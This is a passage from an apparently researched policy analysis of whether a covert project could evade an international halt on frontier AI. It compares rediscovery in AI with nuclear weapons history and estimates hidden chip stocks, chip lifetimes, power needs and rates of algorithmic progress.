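This equals 38 percent when m is about 0.9 over whatever period the rivals had. A field a tenth the size would then have had only a 9 percent chance of making the invention in the same period. The true m, and therefore that chance, was probably higher, because rivals often give up or start copying once they hear that someone else has succeeded. Still, the estimate is a reason to doubt that even important methods would reappear immediately in a much smaller field.

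The model assumes that everyone is equally good at making discoveries and that discoveries come at a steady rate. In practice, they bunch together after a new tool or paper makes them possible. A chip shortage under a halt might also prevent people from testing some of their ideas, though perhaps not most. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites early research on recent AI innovations, which found that about two-thirds took less computing power to develop and test than sixteen H100s provide. The draft treaty he co-wrote would let anyone own that many chips unregistered. He adds that many innovations still have to be shown to work at a larger scale.

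A project rebuilding something that used to exist would also know that a solution is possible. A recent example from AI shows most clearly how much this helps.

### The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and Alibaba and Google had released experimental reasoning models by the end of the year. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot both presented models that they said matched o1 on several tests.

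The two companies had settled on much the same method. Each used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error kind of post-training, and relied heavily on problems whose answers a program could check. Both did without two more elaborate techniques that many researchers had expected to need: a second model that grades each step of the reasoning, and a systematic search through possible next steps, as in programs that play Go.

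DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have worked out the details separately, which makes them a fair case of multiple discovery, though neither was independent of OpenAI. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and published no recipe, but its announcement said that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. Every rival then knew that the approach worked and justified using a lot of chips.

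DeepSeek did have one important piece already. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, it had published a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it later used for its own reasoning model, R1. The model attempts the same problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and each attempt gets a value:

value = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

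Training then makes the attempts with positive values more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek can't have copied this method from o1, although the press had been reporting rumors of a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI since November 2023. In January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and both claims could be true.

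The four months between o1 and R1 therefore measure how long a strong team needed when it already had most of what it needed and had just learned that such a model was possible. Nobody can say how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

### Uninventing nuclear weapons

Rediscovering an idea doesn't restore the skill of using it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with people from the American weapons laboratories to argue that tacit knowledge, or unwritten skill, is essential to designing nuclear weapons. If so, governments could partly uninvent the bomb.

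Nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that equations and computer simulations left a great deal to judgment. The programs simplified the physics, so designers had to judge when to trust them and which small changes to a design would matter. New designers learned this over years of working beside experienced ones and comparing their predictions with test explosions. If governments stopped designing and testing weapons for a generation, the last people with this judgment would retire without passing it on. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that anyone building a bomb after that would have to partly reinvent it, even though the documents would survive and everyone would still know that bombs work.

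They also pointed to how long later bomb projects took. If written knowledge were enough to build a bomb, countries that started after the United States should have finished faster. The American project took about three years, from 1942 to 1945. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, nearly six years later, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

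This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Britain also spent less and had to build reactors to make its plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that better computers and off-the-shelf equipment would make reinvention easier than the original work.

A later episode shows more directly that an organization can forget how to make something. Until 1989, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced a classified warhead material known as Fogbank. When the government decided around 2000 that it needed more, it had kept few records of the process, and most of the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from what they had, but the product wasn't good enough. They eventually found that the original had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that the modern process removed this impurity. The old workers had never known that it mattered, so they couldn't have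 written it down. Production didn't resume until 2008.

### The Nth Country Experiment

An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the country's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, tested whether a few capable people could design a bomb without any secret information. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might try.

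The laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964, and Robert Selden took over when Pipkorn left. They could read anything in the open literature. When they wanted to test part of a design, such as how an arrangement of explosives would behave, they described the test in writing, and experts at the laboratory worked out what would have happened and told them.

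Dobson and Selden rejected a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, as too easy to be interesting. They chose the harder implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. They finished after about three person-years of work spread over two and a half years, and the experiment ended in April 1967. The laboratory's experts judged the design credible. Dobson and Selden later learned that the explosion would have been about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

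This is strong evidence that a small team can recover a basic design from public sources. Two people with no experience did it while the men who had invented the bomb were still in mid-career. But they never had to produce plutonium, machine it or build explosives that went off within a fraction of a millionth of a second of each other, and Fogbank suggests that unwritten skill matters most in this sort of work. The laboratory also gave them reliable answers every time, while real tests can fail for reasons unrelated to the design. And they were designing one crude bomb that only had to work, whereas the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi studied were making light, efficient warheads for missiles.

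A large stock of chips is the closest thing AI has to plutonium. Two good graduates with a library could probably describe a reasonable way to train a large model, and many have done so. The experiment provides little evidence about whether they could run the training on 10,000 smuggled chips.

### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Stalin ordered an all-out effort. It had far more help than Dobson and Selden. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the American project, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet device was largely a copy. The United States also published an official history of its project in August 1945, which explained in general terms what had worked.

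The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and a stolen design, but it still took about a year longer than the Americans had to build a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as a sign that the design wasn't enough. A simpler explanation for much of the delay is that the Soviet Union had very little uranium at first. Its first reactor for making plutonium did not start up until June 1948, and the bomb followed fourteen months later. The designers would have had to wait for plutonium however much they knew.

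Some of the effort went into checking the stolen information. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected it might be false and showed it to only a few scientists, so others had to work out many of the same results for themselves. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved one or two years. Before the first test, Soviet scientists were already working on a design of their own, which was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful. They tested it in 1951.

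Stolen information shortened the Soviet atomic bomb project by perhaps a quarter or a third, but the project would have succeeded without it. A covert AI project with a stolen recipe would still have to gather its chips. Stealing model weights would help much more, because weights can be copied and used directly, unlike a bomb.

### What AI engineers can and can't write down

The main ideas in AI can be passed on in short written descriptions. GRPO can be written on one line, and the basic network design behind today's language models takes a few pages to describe. Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley used the same general approach to teach a small model an arithmetic game with about $30 of computing time.

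Matching a company's full results is harder. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used a plain version of GRPO to train a model with 32 billion weights, which then scored 30 percent on a mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent with the same starting model. The ByteDance team attributed the gap to details that DeepSeek's report had left out, and in March 2025 it published four adjustments that raised its score to 50 percent.

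One of the adjustments follows from the GRPO formula. If the attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average and every value is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. ByteDance's program skipped such problems and drew new ones. This trick is small and obvious once explained, and a strong team had recovered several like it about two months after R1 came out.

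These were omitted details rather than tacit knowledge in the strict sense, because ByteDance could write them down once it had found them. Running a large training job takes a different kind of skill. Meta trained a model the size of GPT-3 on 992 chips and published the team's logbook with its 2022 paper. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers had to decide how far back to restart and whether to make the weight adjustments smaller. A newcomer can read about each of these decisions and still not know what to do when a new run goes wrong in a slightly different way.

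The skill of choosing training data may be even harder to pass on. The companies say little about how they select and mix their data, and researchers often talk about having "taste" in choosing experiments. Like the weapons designers, they seem to develop this taste by making many predictions and finding out which were wrong.

Methods are less likely to be forgotten in AI than in weapons work, partly because much of the method is software. A copy of a program does exactly what the original did, including the parts nobody understood. If the Fogbank process had been a program, copying it would have preserved the impurity. Free software for training across thousands of chips is also widely available, so a team that has never done such training can draw on the experience of people who have. But a covert project with an odd mixture of smuggled chips would have to adapt that software, and could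 not ask the chipmaker for help.

AI skills also go out of date quickly. An engineer who left the field in 2020 would have missed the reasoning models and most of the tools for training them. But a covert project would need only the tools that worked when the halt began, and its engineers could keep practicing with them on small models if those stayed legal. Unless a halt also banned that work, it would probably have to last decades to erase these skills.

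### The top 500 researchers

If unwritten skill matters, the number of people who have it matters too. Scher and his colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. They also estimate that as many as tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

Scher guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps 33 percent of its current rate, though he calls this an uncertain gut estimate. It implies that those 500 people produce two-thirds of the progress. If the other 4,500 researchers at the top companies produced all the rest, each of the 500 would contribute about 18 times as much as each of the others.

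In the simple model, losing the 500 would cut m to a third of its value. A method that the field would otherwise have found about once a year would have a 28 percent chance of being found in any given year, down from 63 percent, and the average wait would grow from one year to three. This delay is useful but much shorter than the one from cutting the whole field to a tenth. By the same arithmetic, a covert project that recruited fifty of the 500 would have about 7 percent of the industry's research ability. Without outside help, it would need around 15 years to make the progress in methods that the industry makes in one, even if it had as many chips per researcher.

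The guess may exaggerate how special leading researchers are. They get more chips and better colleagues than others do, and if they left, somebody else would get both. Merton similarly thought that a great scientist did the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. Fifty famous researchers in a hidden project, without their usual colleagues and computing power, would probably achieve less than their records suggest.

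Former insiders matter most when a project is repeating something they have already done. For that work, an engineer of average talent who has kept a 10,000-chip training run going could be more useful than a leading theorist. A government that watched only the 500 would therefore miss many of the people a covert project would most want to hire.

### Skill stored in models

Scher also assumes that humans do most of the research, which is becoming less true. Language models are trained on papers, public code and years of engineers' discussions about what went wrong. A person trying to train a large model can show a language model an error message or a strange training curve and often get a sensible explanation. This makes scattered experience easier to find, including tricks that somebody mentioned once in a forum and never published.

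A model trained only on text can't learn what nobody wrote down, so it should lack some judgment of the kind the weapons designers had. But developers increasingly train models by having them attempt real programming and research tasks, and those models can learn from trial and error as people do. A developer that used its own models for much of its research could also train them on its private code and experiment records, which would put some of its engineers' knowledge into the weights.

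MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument relied on experts growing old and retiring. AI models don't age, and anyone with a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. If people still have models that are good at AI research after a halt, a covert project could start with much of the skill it would otherwise need years to rebuild.

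## How much computing power could be hidden

A covert project that had the methods, or a model that could supply them, would still need chips. Published estimates put the number available to it at between 10,000 and a few million H100e. The estimates differ partly because the world will have far more chips in 2030 than it has now, and partly because they don't all measure the same thing.

### Missed chips and smuggled chips

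Aaron Scher thinks inspectors under his draft treaty could find the vast majority of existing chips. He guesses they would miss the equivalent of 10,000 to 500,000 H100 chips worldwide, but says nobody really knows.

The best-documented figures are for smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the time, which implies a stock of about 22 million H100e. The AI Futures Project's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent would be 22,000 to 310,000 H100e of that stock, well within Scher's range.

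Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips allegedly smuggled according to indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of that, and no court has yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch discounted the sum for false or exaggerated reports, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling by assuming that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the trade, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median of 530,000 H100e.

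The other method started from the Chinese market. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell, between about 200 and 12,000 a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave a median of 700,000 H100e. A simulation drew thousands of random values for each uncertain quantity and combined the results of the two methods.

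The detection rate is the weakest part of the first method. Epoch allows for a rate from 10 to 80 percent, and the same cases imply eight times as many smuggled chips at 10 percent as at 80 percent. Two other groups have published similar figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated about 100,000 H100e for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 through 2025. The agreement is less reassuring because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed its method of counting dealers from CNAS.

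Evading an export control is also different from hiding chips in violation of a treaty that China has signed. American law forbids the exports, but Epoch AI notes that selling the chips inside China is legal. Smugglers therefore have to deceive American officials and suppliers, but their customers can use the chips without fear of the Chinese police. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to outlaw unregistered clusters, and foreign inspectors could look for them. The count would probably include many smuggled chips, since ordinary companies are using them.

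A cheating government would have an advantage over smugglers, because its own police and officials could help. Even so, it would have trouble hiding all 660,000. By Epoch's estimate, that was about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the companies using it would notice if it disappeared. The smuggling figure is more useful as a measure of how many chips are missing from reliable sales records. The government could draw on those chips, and it would need most of them to reach the top of Scher's range. A private group in a country that enforced the treaty would probably be near the bottom of that range.

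### Why new chips are easier to count

New chips all come from a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks five major designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of them don't make their own processors. Scher and his colleagues say that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light.

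An AI chip also needs very fast memory, or the processor sits idle waiting for data. The usual kind is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Nvidia buys it from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inspectors could therefore count both processors and memory stacks and check both totals against the number of finished chips.

China has a separate, much smaller supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips (880,000 H100e), while Nvidia will make 5.9 million (23 million H100e). *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, forecast that China's total output in 2026 would be 1 to 2 percent of America's.

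Lithography is the first of two bottlenecks that hold Huawei back. Export controls keep ASML's best machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, has to make fine patterns in several passes on older ones. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC's circuits at least a generation behind until the end of the decade. SMIC also loses more chips to defects, and the losses are greatest for large chips. In Epoch's example, a defect rate that spoils 30 percent of small phone processors would spoil 88 percent of processors as large as Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's AI chips take about eight months from blank silicon to finished product, compared with around three for similar processes at TSMC.

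Memory now limits production of Huawei's AI chips more than wafer capacity does. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 silicon wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026, while Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. But Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese HBM. Half will use slower memory, and the remaining half-million or so depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei might make around 1 million H100e a year by 2028, though under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories it could make 12 to 18 million in 2030. Other Chinese designers will compete for the same supplies. Tom's Hardware reported that one of them, Cambricon, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026.

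These quantities are small compared with Nvidia's but large compared with the estimates of hidden chips. Huawei's output for 2026 alone is greater than Epoch's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China through 2025. If inspectors failed to count 5 percent of one year's production, they would miss 44,000 H100e. A treaty would therefore need inspectors in Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

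A hidden stock of Huawei chips would probably be less useful than its H100e figure suggests, because the unit measures theoretical arithmetic speed and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even after Huawei sent its own engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

Existing chips are harder to count because they have already left the factory. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Governments could count most of that quickly. The remaining 29 percent would be over 6 million H100e, spread among many more owners. If governments missed 8 percent of those, the hidden computing power would reach the top of Scher's range.

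Sales records help, but they show who bought a chip, not necessarily who has it now. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, one Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so are, or whether there is an innocent explanation. Inspectors would face thousands of similar questions.

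Inspectors will also have more chips to count each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Nvidia's production alone should roughly double it in 2026. If inspectors always missed the same share, delaying a halt by a year would leave about twice as many chips hidden.

### How a hidden stock shrinks

A covert project that couldn't get new chips would lose the ones it had as they failed. Scher expects this to reduce the number of unmonitored chips over time, though he knows of no good estimates of how fast. The evidence suggests that most chips last longer than the roughly five years one commenter on *AI 2040* expected.

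Many short estimates of chip life measure how long chips are worth running rather than how long they physically last. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that AI hardware loses its value in about three years, although the big technology companies spread its cost over five or six. Owners replace old chips because new ones do more work for the same electricity. A covert project would have no new chips to switch to, so it would run the old ones for as long as they worked. An expert quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) puts the physical life of AI chips at five to ten years. Nvidia's finance chief says chips the company shipped six years ago are still running at full capacity, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so.

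In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the engineer Sean Goedecke traced a popular claim that heavily used chips last "three years at most" to one anonymous Google employee. (GPUs are the type of chip that Nvidia makes.) He found better evidence in a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its chips sat in stacked cages with cold air blowing in from below. In the coolest cage, over 95 percent of the chips survived three years. After six years, more than 90 percent of the chips in that cage's coolest positions were still working, as were more than 60 percent in its warmest. Those six-year figures correspond to annual losses of at most 2 percent and 8 percent, respectively.

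Newer chips draw more power and may be less reliable. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 failures of the chips and 72 of their memory in 54 days, as Tom's Hardware reported. Over a full year that would be

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 percent

This probably overstates how many chips fail permanently, because Meta counted interruptions to training. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,168 Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois for 855 days. Operators could clear many serious errors by resetting the chip or restarting the machine, and the machines were available 99.5 percent of the time.

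Two percent a year and 9 percent a year are therefore reasonable low and high rates for a worked example. If a project starts with 100,000 chips and loses a fraction f of the survivors each year, the number left after t years is

100,000 × (1 − f)^t

| Chips lost each year | Left after five years | Left after ten years | Work done in ten years, compared with no losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90,000 | 82,000 | 91% |
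| 9% | 62,000 | 39,000 | 65% |

At the higher failure rate, the project ends the decade with fewer than half its chips working. It still does about two-thirds of the computing it could have done if none had failed, because the chips that fail do useful work first. For half the chips to fail within five years, as the commenter supposed, about 13 percent of the remaining chips would have to fail each year.

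The real losses could be worse than those in the table. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but old chips may fail more often, and nobody has yet run H100s for ten years. Power supplies and network equipment break too. Cui and colleagues also calculate that a large system needs 5 to 20 percent spare capacity to keep working through faults, so a project with 100,000 chips might have only 80,000 to 95,000 available for a long training run. Even so, wear would slow a ten-year project but probably wouldn't stop it, and it would hardly affect a project that needed only a year or two.

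### How much electricity it would need

A large stock of chips also needs a lot of electricity. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's 15 million H100e, the count published in January 2026, required over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That is roughly 0.7 kilowatts per H100e.

| Hidden stock | Electricity demand | Roughly equal to |
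|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 7 megawatts | A large factory |
| 100,000 H100e | 70 megawatts | 60,000 American homes |
| 500,000 H100e | 350 megawatts | A medium-sized power station |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. An H100 draws up to 0.7 kilowatts by itself, and its share of the power for the server and cooling can double that, so a stock of older chips would need more than the table shows. Newer chips need less. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia says its Rubin generation does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous one.

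A stock of 500,000 H100e would need a power station or a very large grid connection, both hard to hide from satellites and utility records. The hydroelectric dam above the covert project in *AI 2040* could plausibly power a stock that size. The AI Futures Project's median of 1.5 million H100e would need about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, unless most of the chips were much more efficient than today's. Even with 100,000 H100e, the project would be an unusually large customer for the local grid.

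A stock of 10,000 H100e would not stand out in this way, because it would use 7 megawatts, as many ordinary industrial sites do. It could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, in about a month. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of noticing the power supply of a project large enough to attempt years of new research, but a much smaller chance of noticing that of a project that only needed to repeat a known training run.

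## How far better methods and AI researchers could replace chips

A hidden stock of chips becomes more useful as methods improve. If someone finds a way to reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, a training run that would have occupied a hidden cluster for a month takes three days. Let k be the factor by which the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls each year. After t years,

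computing power needed = (original requirement) ÷ k^t

With k = 3, the requirement halves about every seven and a half months, and with k = 10, about every three and a half. Most published estimates of k lie between 3 and 20. The estimates all come from years when the industry was growing quickly and nobody had to hide their work, so k could be quite different under a halt.

### Estimates of k

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that k for pretraining was about 3. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses the same rate. Most of the newer figures Ho reviewed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) are higher.

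| Estimate | What it covers | k | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Epoch AI, from its Capabilities Index | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Aaron Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's overall guess, 2026 | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

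One way to estimate k is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less training computation than any before them, and fit a line to measure how quickly that minimum falls. Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) does this for models from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels was 16× per year, and an average across levels, weighted by his own judgment, was 60×. After also considering other people's work, he expected about 20× for the following year.

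Each line passes through only a few models, so one unusual pair can badly distort it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4, had similar abilities but used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two models alone would show a fivefold gain in a month, or about 240 million-fold in a year. Responding to a similar concern in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher said that some capability levels without the suspect models still gave rates of 16× to 26× per year.

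The other way is to fit an equation to many models at once, with capability depending on training computation and release date. Researchers then attribute any improvement that computation can't explain to better methods. Ho's 2024 analysis did this and assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. But the developers with the most chips often have the best methods too, so the equation can't cleanly separate the effects of chips and methods. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than Ho's paper had estimated. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and now gives only a loose guess of 10, which could easily change.

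A k of 10 is also hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. It implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better data, including text written by other models. Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can save a lot of computation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of a larger model's abilities with 3 percent of its training computation.

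That figure excludes the computation that went into the larger model, so part of the measured k would disappear if a halt left a covert project with no stronger model to distill.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that anyone with a top gaming card, which cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion weights that LG released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, close to the 75 percent that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months before.

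Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the real gap may be longer. In its data, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored within a point of each other on the same science test, but Qwen3's rating was 60 points lower on LMArena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. By the usual rating formula, people would prefer Qwen3's answer over GPT-4.1's about 41 percent of the time.

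The finding shows that once weights are public, very modest hardware can soon run a model close to the previous year's frontier. It doesn't show that someone with a gaming card could rebuild a banned model, because developers still trained these small models on large clusters.

The computing power needed to run each AI worker also limits how many a fixed stock of chips can support. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked prices for open-weight models because any hosting company can offer them, so competition should keep prices close to cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, it found that efficiency improved about threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At that rate, a hidden cluster could run about three times as many AI workers of a given ability each year with the same chips.

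### How many chips it takes to invent a method

If better methods came only from huge experiments, a halt that removed most chips would also bring k down. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) tested this premise. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he used the original paper to add up the computation in its experiments and noted how much hardware the inventors had.

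About half of the innovations would have needed no more than eight H100s, or no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Scher's figure of about two-thirds is for the draft treaty's looser limits of sixteen H100s or 10²² FLOP. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in a little over a day.

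Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and nobody had to train a model to check the answer. Some still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, which splits a training job across machines, required hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Barnett concluded that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But he counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts and the later work of proving that a method works in large models. He also gave minor adjustments the same weight as the Transformer, and excluded post-training and anything that closed companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would probably use them more carefully than the inventors of these methods did.

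The computation used to develop innovations has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year excluding those that took almost none. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Someone with sixteen chips would struggle to keep up, but a covert project with 10,000 H100e could run the experiments for such an innovation in about three days.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

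Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much each new method had actually saved. Ho's 2024 paper implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer parts with older ones, and measured how much extra computation the network then needed. They described each improvement by a function f, defined so that

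computation with the new method = C ÷ f(C)

where C is the computation the old method would need for the same result. If f is the same at every C, a cheap test reveals the gain. If f grows with C, the method saves more in large training runs than in small ones.

The gains identified at small scale total less than a hundredfold, even with other papers' estimates added for better data and other changes the experiments didn't test. Most individual changes saved less than half the computation. Their effects also overlapped, so combining them gave a 7.9-fold improvement rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

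Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose value grew with scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to Transformers. In one comparison of small models, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient. By extrapolation, an early version of it would have been 352 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a scale typical of notable models in 2023. The other change was a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. The whole calculation for 2023 is

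352 (Transformers) × 3.7 (better balance) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Because these gains multiply, each change's share of the credit is usually measured by the logarithm of its gain. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on computing power, including legal ones, might substantially slow progress in methods.

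The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, the largest of which used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, under an hour's work for one H100. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷. Ho's 2024 paper also looked for this kind of scale dependence and found it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as proven that past progress favored large scales. Ho now thinks that scale matters but is reluctant to rely so heavily on one study, and points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation. Better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does. Ho's caution seems right, given how small the experiments were.

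### Whether the findings conflict

Barnett measured how much computing power it took to invent a method, and Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the method later saved. Both can be right. For example, one H100 could repeat the Transformer's original experiments in about a day, yet the Transformer accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Barnett disagrees with them about what limits on computing power would do, and the effect depends on how many chips a project has.

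Keeping clusters small would offer little protection against methods that already exist. In Gundlach and colleagues' work, "small scale" means training runs lasting seconds to minutes on one modern chip. Sixteen H100s could perform 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in about three and a half weeks, so even the owner of a small unregistered cluster could get the full benefit of the Transformer.

Scale dependence is a bigger obstacle to finding the next such method. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A researcher who ran only the small test would see a modest improvement and might move on. Similarly, Ho says that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the same technique worked very well on larger models. Conversely,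 many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

A hidden team might therefore invent something important without realizing it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that a project with a fixed budget still gets the full increase in capability from each new method if gains don't depend on scale, but may get much less than a company with larger training runs if they do.

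No study has measured k under a halt. A gain of less than a hundredfold from 2012 to 2023 works out to a factor of about 1.5 a year, which is a reasonable low estimate for a project that must find its own methods and test them on few chips. The historical figure of 3 seems a reasonable high estimate if the halt also restricts research. Ho's figure of 10 includes gains from distilling ever-stronger models and from the work of a large, well-funded industry, much of which a strict halt would end. Under a deal like Plan A, where companies keep publishing, k could be higher than 3. A steady rate would be irrelevant if someone made a single discovery of the kind Byrnes expects.

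### AI models as researchers

AI researchers could push k back up, because a covert project that couldn't hire experts could run models instead. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is one important part of a researcher's job.

Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended tasks similar to the research that frontier companies do. In each task, the model under test proposes an experiment, a separate coding model carries it out, and the first model uses the result to choose the next experiment. The coding model is always the same, so the model under test gets no advantage from being good at programming. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours of elapsed time. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

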